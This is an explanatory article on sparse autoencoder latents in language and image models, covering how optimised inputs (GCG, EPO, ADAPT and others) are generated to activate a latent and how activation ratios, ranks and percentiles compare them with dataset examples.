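# How to evaluate feature visualisations of sparse autoencoder latents against dataset activations

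## What are latents, feature visualisations and dataset examples?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another network, usually a language model or an image model. It reconstructs that activity using a large set of units called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent responds to something recognisable, such as Arabic script or text about magnets. Training doesn't label the latents, so researchers have to investigate what each one responds to. One way is to run the model over a collection of ordinary texts or images and keep the dataset examples on which the latent is most active. Another is feature visualisation, which uses optimisation to build an input that activates the latent strongly. Evaluating a feature visualisation against dataset activations means comparing this input with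 the dataset examples. The comparison is not straightforward, because the optimised input can activate the latent more strongly than any ordinary one and still give a poor idea of what the latent responds to.

### How an SAE turns activity into latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it has one activation vector per token, a list of often thousands of numbers that later layers use in their computations. An image transformer does the same with patches of a picture. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) studies one that has 768 numbers for each of 14 × 14 patches.

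An SAE takes one activation vector x at a time. Its encoder turns x into a longer list z, with one number per latent, and its decoder tries to get x back from z:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

W and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The i-th entry of z is the activation of latent i on that token. Each latent also has one column of D, a fixed direction in the space of activation vectors. The rebuilt vector x̂ is therefore c plus the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its activation. (Some versions subtract a constant from x first, which amounts to a different b.)

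Nothing in these two lines makes z sparse. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of a language model with a single layer, got sparsity from the training loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term grows as the rebuilt vector gets further from the original. The second, the penalty, grows with the latents' activations, so training keeps a latent active only where it improves the reconstruction by more than it adds to the penalty. The penalty also shrinks the activations that remain. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced it with a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Their largest SAE, trained on GPT-4 activations, had 16 million latents.

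For a toy case, take activation vectors of only two numbers and a latent with encoder weights (2, −1) and constant −1. On the sentence "the magnet pulled iron" it might behave like this:

| Token | Activation vector x | Before ReLU | Activation of the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0.2, 0.9) | −1.5 | 0 |
| magnet | (2.5, 0.5) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| pulled | (1.0, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| iron | (1.3, 0.5) | 1.1 | 1.1 |

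On "magnet", the decoder adds 3.5 times the latent's direction to c. If that direction is (0.7, −0.1) and c is (0, 0.8), the SAE rebuilds (2.45, 0.45), close to the original (2.5, 0.5), without using any other latents. Four tokens are too few to tell whether the latent represents magnets, metals, or anything in a physics textbook.

### Why latents and not neurons

For years, researchers tried to interpret a network's own units, its neurons, but many neurons respond to a mixture of things. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows a neuron in an image classifier that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

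The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works only if each feature is rarely active. Otherwise, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), interference between features cancels the benefit. If this explanation is right, the units worth studying are directions in activation space, and an SAE is a tool for finding them.

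Bricken and colleagues tested whether latents are easier to interpret than neurons. An annotator scored 412 slices of activity from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form any hypothesis about it. The median slice of a latent scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The gap is large, but the annotator was one of the authors and the model was tiny. The team also shuffled the model's weights at random and trained an SAE on the result. They still got many latents for single tokens such as "span" and "file", although the other latents made little sense. Some latents that look interpretable may therefore reflect the text more than anything the model has learned.

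### The reference dataset and what researchers record on it

A reference dataset is a fixed collection of texts or images on which researchers record a latent's ordinary activations. They run the model and the SAE over all of it and keep a few statistics for each latent.

Density is the share of tokens (or images) on which the latent is active. If the magnet sentence were the whole dataset, the toy latent would have a density of 0.75. Real latents are usually active far less often. Of the 4,096 that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 292 were active on fewer than one example in a million, and another 168 on none of 100 million. Researchers call latents that never activate dead, but whether a latent counts as dead depends on the dataset and on a cut-off. Gao and colleagues use a cut-off of 10 million tokens without an activation.

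The reference maximum is a latent's highest activation in the dataset, 3.5 in the toy case. Raw activations have no common scale, so an activation of 20 may be ordinary for one latent and unheard of for another. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that edit text to activate a latent, divides by this maximum to make latents comparable. The maximum is only the highest value found so far, so more data can raise it but not lower it.

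A histogram of a latent's activations shows how many tokens activate it at each strength, which the maximum activation alone does not. Latent 3450 in Bricken and colleagues' SAE, for example, seems to detect Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent. The Arabic share is only 25% among the weakest activations, but 98% above an activation of 5.

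Class labels on images allow a further statistic, the label entropy that Lim and colleagues compute for each latent. It is zero when all the latent's top images belong to one class and rises as the images come from more classes.

### Three ways to explain a latent

Dataset search, the standard method, records the reference inputs with the highest activations for each latent, called its maximally activating examples. A single pass over the dataset covers every latent. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes a pass over about 83.5 million tokens of mathematics that yielded the top five tokens for 99% of 131,072 latents. However, a researcher who later wants examples for one new direction, or for a combination of latents, must repeat the whole pass.

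A search can only find examples that the dataset contains. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), the top sentences for one neuron of the language model BERT suggest that it responds to song titles, but its top sentences in a Wikipedia-based dataset have nothing to do with song titles. The top examples can also be more consistent than the rest. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons with several meanings appear to have only one until somebody looks at weaker activations. Two features may also always occur together in a dataset. If every top example for a latent is a recipe in French, we can't tell from the examples whether the latent responds to cooking or to French.

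That last problem was the original argument for generated inputs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made it in 2017, for image classifiers and mostly for neurons, well before anyone applied SAEs to large language models. Optimisation, they argued, separates the causes of an activation from things that merely accompany the causes. A method that starts from noise and changes the image only in ways that raise the activation has no reason to add grass to a dog just because photographed dogs often stand on grass. In symbols, it looks for

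x* = argmax fᵢ(x)

where x is now the whole input and fᵢ(x) the activation of latent i on it. The argument is plausible, but a later experiment gives it little support. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, people had to predict how covering part of an image would change a unit's activation. They were right 67% of the time with generated images, 66–67% with alternatives such as dataset samples, and 60% with no images at all.

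The 2017 article gives an example of what a single optimised image can leave out. For one neuron, plain optimisation produced eyes and downward curves, which might have suggested that the neuron responds to the tops of dogs' heads. Optimising several images with a reward for differing produced some without eyes, and the common element was fur texture. Dataset examples supported this, including a spoon with the right colour and texture. A search over ordinary images finds such variety without a special reward, along with weak and moderate activations, whereas optimisation tends to return a single extreme.

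Generating an input needs no corpus, but it requires a separate run for each latent. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) compares four ways of building prompts for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and reports about 80 seconds per run on one GPU. At that rate, the roughly 16,000 latents in one of the paper's SAEs would take about fifteen days. A run may also fail, because text consists of discrete tokens and an optimiser easily gets stuck far below the reference maximum.

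The remaining option is a text description, which a language model writes after reading some activating examples, such as "text in Arabic script". Descriptions are short and searchable, and a reader can take in hundreds. But they miss whatever the examples miss, and they can be wrong in ways that are easy to overlook. Gao and colleagues recall a unit that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored well because it covers every case where the unit activates, and the scoring barely penalised it for also covering cases where the unit is silent. Catching such errors requires predicting activations on a lot of text where the latent is silent, which is expensive. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues estimated that using a large language model to predict 100,000 latents on a single passage of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000.

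### Four meanings of "characterises"

The claim that a generated input characterises a latent may mean that the input activates the latent strongly. This is the easiest version of the claim to check, since it takes one run of the model. But an input can activate a latent strongly and still be meaningless to people. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that optimisation without constraints produces images full of noise that still activate the neuron strongly.

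A stricter claim is that the input activates this latent and not others. An SAE with more latents than its activation vector has dimensions cannot keep all their directions perpendicular, so one input can activate several latents whose directions overlap. Some latents also respond to different parts of the same subject. Bricken and colleagues' latent 3450 does not fire on the Arabic prefix "al-", but latent 3134 does. Where the tokeniser splits an Arabic letter in two, latent 3399 fires on the first half and 3450 on the second. A generated line of Arabic could activate 3450 arbitrarily strongly without showing a reader how it differs from these related latents.

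Or the claim may be that the input represents what usually activates the latent. The inputs that activate a latent most strongly may not be typical of it. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) looked for a latent for Brazil in an SAE trained on the image model DINOv2. They found one that fires on Brazilian scenes, but its maximally activating examples in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were lamps.

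Generated texts show the same split on a larger scale. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to write texts that activate a given direction, and tested it on 512 latents. For 31% of them, the best of eight generated texts activated the latent more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens. But descriptions that another model wrote from the generated texts matched only 38% of the unseen corpus passages that activate the latent, against 71% for descriptions written from corpus examples. They also matched fewer of the passages that do not activate it, so they were accurate but narrow. The paper attributes this to a lack of variety in the generated texts, which may be right, but choosing more varied texts did not close the gap.

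Finally, the input may let a person see the pattern. Whether it does depends on the latent and on what the person already knows. Cardoso and colleagues gave their human judges a rating scale with a separate grade for prompts that would not reveal the pattern on their own, but whose pattern makes sense once the judge knows the answer.

Dividing a generated input's activation by the reference maximum measures only how strongly the input activates the latent. Judging selectivity requires the activations of the other latents on the same input. Judging whether the input is typical requires the whole histogram and the examples behind it, and people have to judge whether the input is readable.

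## How are inputs generated to activate a latent?

### Gradient ascent on images

For images, the standard method is gradient ascent. It starts from random noise and calculates how the latent's activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. These rates of change form the gradient, and every step moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation:

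x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

Here x is the image, f is the latent's activation and η is the step size. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) compares this to training a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. The same procedure works for an SAE latent, because the gradient can pass through the encoder as it does through the layers before it. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) shows the stages for a latent in an SAE trained on the image classifier ResNet-18. The noise first turns into circles and then into objects with the texture of a golf ball.

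Without constraints, the process tends to produce the noisy images described earlier. *Feature Visualization* traces part of the problem to strided convolutions and pooling, which many image models use to shrink the picture between layers. Both operations create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, and gradient ascent adds these to the image at every step. Zhu and Cangelosi add that networks are sensitive to fine detail that natural images contain little of.

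Researchers therefore use regularisers, which are penalties or constraints that favour more natural images. They can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at each step, although this removes real edges along with the noise. They can also shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the latent after these changes are strengthened. A stronger constraint is to search only among images that a generative model can produce. These images look the most like photographs, but it is hard to tell what came from the network under study and what from the generative model.

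Most images in the 2017 article also depend on a change of variables. The optimiser adjusts z, the strengths of the different-frequency waves that add up to the image, instead of the pixels. Zhu and Cangelosi's version builds an image from z, transforms it at random, moves z along the gradient, and repeats this 1,000 times. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling of up to 5%. The article leaves open whether the change of variables only speeds up the search or also leads it to different images.

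### Why text is harder

Gradient ascent can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't change a token slightly, because tokens are discrete. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that its first layer takes as input, and gradient ascent can adjust those numbers freely. However, the result usually isn't the embedding of any real token. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) note in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that replacing it with the nearest real token's embedding can produce low activations.

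Another workaround is to optimise a probability distribution over tokens, such as 70% "magnet" and 30% "coin". According to Thompson and colleagues, attempts of this kind failed on BERT and had moderate success on smaller models. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) instead optimises such a distribution to find a label from which a language model can predict a latent's activations, but the label itself need not activate the latent.

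The alternative is to search among actual tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, so the search can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

### GCG: swapping one token at a time

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues developed in 2023 for adversarial prompting, uses the gradient only to suggest which tokens to try. It represents each token of the prompt as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this vector by the model's embedding matrix gives the token's embedding. Because multiplication is differentiable, a single backward pass through the model gives an estimate for every possible token at every position. If g is the gradient of the activation with respect to the embedding at one position, then replacing token u with token v should change the activation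 by about

g · (e_v − e_u)

where e_u and e_v are the two embeddings. Each iteration of GCG has four steps:

1. Compute these estimates for the current prompt.
2. At each position, make a shortlist of the k tokens with the best estimates.
3. Create a batch of candidate prompts, each with one token replaced by a random choice from the shortlist for its position.
4. Run the model on all the candidates and keep the one with the highest activation.

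Cardoso and colleagues ran 50 iterations on ten-token prompts, with a shortlist of 512 tokens and 32 candidates per iteration.

As an example, suppose that the prompt is "she dropped the coin" and that a magnet latent has an activation of 0.5 on the last token. Embeddings have only two numbers, the one for "coin" is (0.5, 1.0), and g at that position is (1.0, −0.4). Four possible replacements for "coin" might look like this:

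| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change | Activation after the swap | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hammer | (2.0, 0.5) | +1.7 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| magnet | (1.5, 0.5) | +1.2 | 3.1 | +2.6 |
| spoon | (0.9, 1.0) | +0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| comma | (0.2, 1.5) | −0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 |

With a shortlist of three, GCG never tries the comma, although it would have helped. "Hammer" has a higher estimate than "magnet", but "magnet" does far better when the model is run, so GCG keeps it. The estimates are unreliable because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to an embedding, while a swap replaces the embedding with a quite different one.

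### How good is the gradient estimate?

Cardoso and colleagues tested the estimate on 50 latents of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they took the GCG runs that ended with the highest and lowest activation and revisited the intermediate prompts. For each prompt, they generated 128 new candidate swaps, half from GCG's procedure with a shortlist of 1,024 tokens and half by sampling tokens to which the language model assigned high probability at that position. They then recorded which swaps raised the activation and how the gradient had ranked them.

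GCG's top-ranked candidate tokens were only slightly more likely to yield an improvement than those at the bottom of the shortlist. But they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain, because they occasionally produced unusually large improvements.

The gradient is still of some use despite the even spread, because every token on the shortlist already ranks among the best 1,024 in a much larger vocabulary. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, the better-ranked ones brought more improvements. The swaps sampled from the language model's predictions showed a different weakness, which is that some of the improvements came from tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting, whose estimates were so bad that GCG would never shortlist them.

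GCG's results also vary from run to run. Cardoso and colleagues ran it on 50 latents, a sample weighted towards difficult ones, three times from each of two starting prompts. Final activations typically differed by a fifth of the reference maximum between runs from the same prompt. Starting from text written by a language model gave a better result than random tokens in 62% of cases. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that no strongly activating prompt exists.

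### BEAST: adding likely tokens

BEAST, a 2024 method by Sadasivan and colleagues that also comes from adversarial prompting, doesn't use gradients. Cardoso and colleagues reduce it to a plain beam search. The search keeps a fixed number of partial prompts, called the beam. At each step, it extends every prompt with several next tokens sampled from the model's predictions, scores the results by how strongly they activate the latent, and keeps the best as the next beam. Their tests used a beam of 128 prompts with 32 continuations each, which gave 4,096 candidates at each of ten steps. This takes little compute for the number of candidates, because the same run of the model provides both a prompt's activation and the predictions for its next token.

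BEAST's weakness is that it never revises a token it has already placed. This matters because Cardoso and colleagues measure the activation on the last token, which changes each time the search adds one. If a latent fires only on "magnet", the best token to add is always "magnet", so the search drifts towards "magnet magnet magnet", even if a single "magnet" after a better context would activate the latent more strongly.

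### EPO: trading activation against fluency

GCG often returns gibberish, because nothing in its objective favours ordinary language. Thompson and colleagues designed Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) to add the textual counterpart of an image regulariser, a penalty on improbable text. For a prompt t of n tokens, the objective is

L_λ(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) Σᵢ H(m(t≤ᵢ), tᵢ₊₁)

Here f(t) is the activation, and m(t≤ᵢ) is the language model's prediction after the first i tokens. H is the cross-entropy, which is close to zero when the model gives the next token a high probability and grows as that probability falls. The weight λ sets how much activation the search gives up for more fluent text. Suppose a garbled prompt has an activation of 10 and an average cross-entropy of 8, while a readable one has 6 and 4. With λ = 0.5, the garbled prompt scores higher, with 6 against 4. With λ = 2, the readable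 prompt scores higher, with −2 against −6.

The best λ varies between latents, and Thompson and colleagues had no reliable rule for choosing it in advance. EPO therefore uses several values at once. In their experiments, it maintained eight prompts, each with a different λ between 0.1 and 10. In every iteration, it made 32 variants of each prompt by GCG-style swaps, then kept the highest-scoring of all 256 variants for each λ. GCG is the special case with a single prompt and λ = 0.

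The result approximates a Pareto frontier, a set of prompts in which none is both more fluent and more activating than another. For one neuron in the second layer of the language model Pythia-12B, "HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap" had an activation of 2.59 and a cross-entropy of about 4.4, compared with an average cross-entropy of 3.7 for ordinary passages of the same length. At the less fluent end of the frontier, a string of fragments beginning "OPLE COURT) st AdditionalAttoursshinelicense" had an activation of 6.71 and a cross-entropy of about 12. Researchers can choose among these prompts afterwards, but the frontier doesn't show whether fluent prompts are more informative.

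EPO also gets stuck easily, even though every 30 iterations it discards all but one of its prompts and rebuilds the population from the one it keeps. Across 60 runs on one neuron, the maximum activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Two-token words are a typical obstacle, because changing either token alone makes the text less fluent and may not raise the activation. The settings also rely on activations and cross-entropy having a similar scale, so the same λ may hardly affect the search for a latent with large activations but dominate it for one with small activations.

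Thompson and colleagues worked with neurons, output tokens and random directions. In *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization* (2024), Shabalin, Tan and colleagues applied EPO to SAE latents in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B. They drew replacement tokens from the model's predictions and sometimes changed several tokens at once or moved a token to another position. In Gemma, the fluency penalty led to prompts that began with fragments such as "increa" and "secon", because the model gave these high probabilities at the start of a text. The team fixed this by putting a standard chat opening before each prompt.

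They scored prompts by the dot product of the activation vector with the latent's decoder direction, without the SAE's constant or scaling. This score still varies when the latent is inactive, whereas the ReLU output is flat at zero and gives no gradient. But the score isn't the latent's activation, so calculating an activation ratio requires first running the finished prompt through the SAE.

### Letting a language model rewrite the prompt

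*ContextBench* extends EPO in two ways, both meant to change several tokens at once. Every 50 iterations, EPO-Assist gives GPT-4o the current prompts, ranked by activation. GPT-4o writes new prompts, including grammatical paraphrases of the best ones, and these join the population for further gradient-guided swaps. GPT-4o is given no dataset examples or descriptions of the latent, so it can only work from the ranked prompts.

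EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps using the text on both sides. Every 15 iterations, the method keeps the quarter of tokens with the highest activations and each other token with 25% probability, and LLaDA rewrites the rest. In a 36-token prompt, about 16 tokens stay and 20 change. Ranking the tokens requires a separate activation for each one, which SAE latents provide.

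Neither extension adds much to the running time. One EPO step takes about 1.05 seconds on the benchmark's hardware, compared with 0.55 seconds for a call to LLaDA and 6.8 seconds for a call to GPT-4o. Over 150 steps, the LLaDA calls add roughly 4% and the GPT-4o calls roughly 13%. As with learned priors for images, a second model that rewrites the prompt may introduce wording that has little to do with the latent.

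### ADAPT: several searches side by side

Cardoso and colleagues built ADAPT by combining parts of the other methods. It begins with a beam search from 5,000 single tokens, divided into three groups that don't compete. Unlike BEAST, this search can also insert likely tokens in the middle of a prompt, which avoids the "magnet magnet magnet" problem. The search returns the best prompts from any step, so the prompts may differ in length.

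The main loop then runs for 25 iterations, each with an equal chance of using a gradient-guided, GCG-style swap or a logit-swap. A logit-swap replaces a token with one sampled from the model's predictions, so it can reach the punctuation that the gradient undervalues. Because logit-swaps need no backward pass, ADAPT can carry 20 prompts into those iterations, compared with 10 for the gradient-guided ones.

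ADAPT differs most from EPO in how it selects prompts. EPO selects from the whole population, which can quickly fill with minor variations on one prompt. ADAPT reserves two places for each group's best prompts, even if that group scores poorly. The remaining places go to the candidates that improve most on their own group's previous best, and no group may take more than twice its proportional share. A group that starts slowly can therefore stay in the population long enough to produce better prompts.

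The fluency penalty starts near zero and rises along an S-shaped curve:

λ_t = λ_max / (1 + exp(−s(t − t_mid)))

Here t is the iteration, t_mid is the point of steepest increase, and s controls the steepness. The maximum weight in the experiments was 3. Researchers can also set a cross-entropy threshold below which a prompt receives no penalty. At the end, ADAPT returns the surviving prompt with the highest activation, regardless of its fluency. Cardoso and colleagues report that ADAPT beats the other three methods on most latents.

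### Activating two latents at once

The same searches can look for a prompt that activates two latents together. Simply adding the two activations, a and b, lets the optimiser raise one and ignore the other. Shabalin and colleagues, and later Cardoso and colleagues, used an objective that rewards balance:

(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10

Activations of 8 and 0 score 8, whereas activations of 4 and 4 score 4,096. For a latent that responds to Marvel films and one that responds to magnets, ADAPT found a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the character Tony Stark. For other pairs, there may be no prompt that activates both latents, particularly if each fires only on its own narrow set of tokens and both have to be active at the same position.

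## How is a generated input scored against the dataset?

If a search returns a prompt that activates a latent at 36, we can't tell from that number alone whether the search went well, because raw activations have no common scale. Researchers therefore compare the prompt's activation with those of dataset examples. There are several ways to do this, and they can lead to conflicting conclusions about the same prompt.

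### Why raw activations can't be averaged

The scale of a latent's activations is partly a convention, because doubling the activations and halving the length of the latent's decoder direction gives the same reconstruction. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum et al., 2024), a release of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, fixes the length of every decoder direction at 1, so a latent's activation is the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction.

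This still doesn't put different layers on a common scale, because the model's own activation vectors vary in length by orders of magnitude between layers. During training, Lieberum and colleagues divided the vectors at each location by a constant c, which let them use similar training settings everywhere. Afterwards they adjusted the SAE's parameters so that it could take the original vectors. For a plain ReLU encoder, the adjustment looks like this:

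c · ReLU(W(x/c) + b) = ReLU(Wx + cb)

The left side is the activation on the shortened vector, multiplied by c. The right side is the activation of an encoder that takes the original vector x. This encoder's activations are c times as large as those on the shortened vector, so a latent in a layer with long vectors tends to have large activations regardless of what it responds to.

An average of raw activations mostly reflects the latents with the largest scales. For example, suppose two methods are tested on two latents with reference maxima of 10 and 400. The first method reaches 9 and 300, and the second reaches 5 and 320. The second method has the higher average, 162.5 against 154.5, although it did much worse on the first latent and only slightly better on the second. Dividing each activation by its latent's reference maximum gives averages of 0.83 for the first method and 0.65 for the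 second.

### Activation ratio and activation rank

Dividing a generated input's activation by that of the best dataset example predates its use on SAEs. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) evaluated a method for finding images that excite neurons in the visual cortex, using units of image classifiers as stand-ins. For a unit trained to detect goldfish, the best of 1.4 million ImageNet photographs produced an activation of 40.55 and the generated image produced 72.42, a ratio of 1.79. They called this ratio the relative activation, and images with a ratio above 1 "super stimuli".

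Cardoso and colleagues use the same ratio for latents of a language model and add a rank. They take the reference values from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes top examples and statistics for SAE latents. Let a be the activation of the generated prompt, and let a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ … ≥ a₁₅ be the activations of the top 15 dataset examples after the removal of duplicates. Then

activation ratio = a / a₁

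activation rank = 1 + the number of these 15 examples with an activation above a

A prompt with rank 1 beats every dataset example, and a prompt with rank 16 is worse than all 15. The same prompt, with an activation of 36, can score quite differently depending on the examples:

| Top 15 dataset examples | Activation ratio | Activation rank |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 38, 37, 35, then lower values | 0.90 | 4 |
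| 40, then 14 values between 39 and 40 | 0.90 | 16 |
| 72, 35, 34, then lower values | 0.50 | 2 |

The ratio is the same in the first two rows because it uses only the top example. In the third row, a single passage at 72 halves the ratio, although the prompt scores higher than everything else in the dataset. That passage might be the clearest case of what the latent responds to, or an oddity such as a corrupted table. The ratio also depends on how much text the researchers searched.

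The rank is less sensitive to one extreme example, but it discards distances. In the second row, a prompt at 38.9 and a prompt that doesn't activate the latent at all would both have rank 16. Similarly, a prompt that barely beats the top example and one that triples it would both have rank 1. Rank 16 may also be a better result than it seems. A latent that is active on 0.1% of 100 million tokens has 100,000 active tokens, so 15 examples from different passages may all come from the tiny fraction with the highest activations. A prompt just below them could still activate the latent more strongly than 99.9% of its active tokens do.

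Web text is full of repeated notices and templates, and these duplicates can change a prompt's rank. If ten copies of one sentence reach an activation of 40 and the next example reaches 38, a prompt at 39 has rank 11. Removing the duplicates moves it to rank 2, but its ratio to the dataset maximum stays at 0.975.

Cardoso and colleagues also use the rank to divide runs into successes and failures, with a cut-off they call arbitrary. They count a rank "greater than 5" as a success. This contradicts their definition, under which higher numbers are worse, so they presumably mean 5 or lower.

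### Percentiles, and why sparse latents break them

A generated input's percentile is the share of reference inputs that activate the latent less strongly. It uses the whole histogram of activations instead of the top few examples. A researcher might count a search as successful if the generated input passes the 99th percentile.

This test is nearly useless for a sparse latent if the percentile is taken over all inputs. If the latent is active on 0.1% of tokens, its activation is zero on the other 99.9%, so the 99th percentile is zero and any activation passes, however weak. The same is true of every latent with a density below 1%, which includes most of the latents researchers study. *ContextBench* excludes latents that are active on more than 2% of tokens and, for its Gemma SAE, counts a density above 0.5% as high, so even some of its high-density latents could have a 99th percentile of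 zero.

The remedy is to take the percentile over active tokens only. If d is the density and q is the prompt's percentile among active tokens, written as a fraction, its percentile among all tokens is

1 − d(1 − q)

For a density of 0.1%, the two compare as follows:

| Strength of the activation | Percentile among active tokens | Percentile among all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Barely above zero | 0 | 99.9 |
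| Median active token | 50 | 99.95 |
| Top tenth of active tokens | 90 | 99.99 |
| Top hundredth of active tokens | 99 | 99.999 |

The first column separates weak activations from strong ones, while the second squeezes them all into the last tenth of a percentage point.

Percentiles also change with the unit of text. Suppose a researcher records only the highest activation in each passage of 128 tokens. If active tokens were scattered independently, about 12% of passages would contain at least one, and the 99th percentile over passages would be well above zero. Real active tokens tend to cluster, which lowers that share. A percentile is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher says whether it was computed over tokens or passages, and whether it includes all of them or only the active ones.

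Restricting the percentile to active tokens also causes problems. If a rare latent has only 20 active tokens in the dataset, each one accounts for five percentage points. The weakest activations may also have little to do with what the latent seems to detect. For the Arabic-script latent described earlier, only a quarter of the weakest activations fell on Arabic, so beating the median active token may not mean much.

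Some autoencoders have no clear boundary between active and inactive latents. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) describes a design without a ReLU, whose latents can take tiny non-zero values. One latent corresponds to possessive pronouns such as "their" and "her", and 99% of its activations in a sample of 128,000 were smaller than 0.00002. The 99th percentile is not zero, but a prompt can pass it while barely activating the latent. Taking a percentile over only the active tokens would first require a cut-off for what counts as active.

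Thompson and colleagues used random prompts as the baseline for another score. They were studying random directions in a language model rather than latents. For each direction, they measured how well the activation vectors of 1,024 prompts made of random tokens aligned with it, then calculated

z = (a − μ) / σ

where a is the alignment that the generated prompt achieves, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the random prompts. This puts different directions on one scale without a corpus search. It works because a direction has some alignment with every prompt, positive or negative.

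SAE latents don't behave like that. If a latent activates at 1 on one random prompt in a thousand and is zero on the rest, the standard deviation is about 0.03, and a prompt with an activation of 10 gets a z-score of about 316. If the latent is zero on every random prompt, the standard deviation is also zero and the z-score is undefined.

### Summarising many latents

A comparison of methods covers dozens or hundreds of latents, so researchers have to summarise the scores. The mean ratio is the obvious choice, but a few latents can dominate it. Suppose that method A has a ratio of 0.8 on nine latents and 3.0 on a tenth, while method B has 0.95 on all ten:

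| Summary | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ratio | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| Median ratio | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Share of latents with a ratio above 1 | 10% | 0% |
| Share of latents on which the method wins | 10% | 90% |

A's mean is 1.02, but its prompts match or beat the dataset for only one latent in ten. B never beats the dataset, although it comes close every time.

Real results can be far more lopsided. When *ContextBench* scored EPO's prompts by their average activation over the text, the mean score was 17.6 and the median 4.1, with one score of about 651. In such cases the median is more informative than the mean, preferably reported with the spread. Xiao and Kreiman, for instance, show the whole distribution for 100 units per layer, with the median and quartiles marked.

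The share of ratios above 1 is easy to understand and equals the share of prompts with rank 1. But it counts a ratio of 0.99 as a failure and 1.01 as a success, and it depends on the size of the corpus because the reference maximum does.

The pairwise win rate is the share of latents that one method's prompt activates more strongly than another's. It doesn't need a reference maximum, because dividing both activations by the same positive number can't change which is larger. But it doesn't show how large the differences are, or whether either prompt activates the latent nearly as strongly as the dataset examples do.

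*ContextBench* gives a win rate of 60% for EPO-Inpainting over plain EPO, with a 95% confidence interval from 50.5% to 69.6%. The interval comes from bootstrapping, which recalculates the win rate on thousands of random resamples of the data. This is fairly weak evidence of an advantage, because the lower end of the interval is so close to 50%. Plain EPO wins on 37% of latents, and the remaining 3% are presumably ties.

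Some tests account for the size of the differences, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Cardoso and colleagues use. It ranks the latents by the absolute difference between the two methods, then compares the sum of the ranks for the latents where each method wins. A method that wins narrowly on many latents and loses badly on a few can therefore do worse on this test than its win rate suggests. If the differences are between raw activations rather than ratios, the latents with the largest scales tend to get the highest ranks.

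Researchers must also decide how to score a latent when a method finds no acceptable prompt for it. *ContextBench* restricts its main comparison to prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, roughly the range of human text. GCG produced such a prompt for 80 of the 102 Gemma latents, and EPO for 101. GCG's average leaves out the other 22 latents, which makes it look better than it would if they counted as failures. The averages also seem to pool all qualifying prompts, 124 for GCG and 754 for EPO, so latents with more qualifying prompts count for more.

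### Which token counts?

A ratio is only meaningful if its numerator and denominator measure the same thing. A latent's activations across a text's tokens can be summarised as one number in several ways. In the toy sentence "the magnet pulled iron", the activations were 0, 3.5, 0.4 and 1.1, so the peak is 3.5, the last token's activation is 1.1, and the mean is 1.25. If the reference maximum is a peak of 7, the prompt's ratio is 0.50, 0.16 or 0.18, depending on the summary used.

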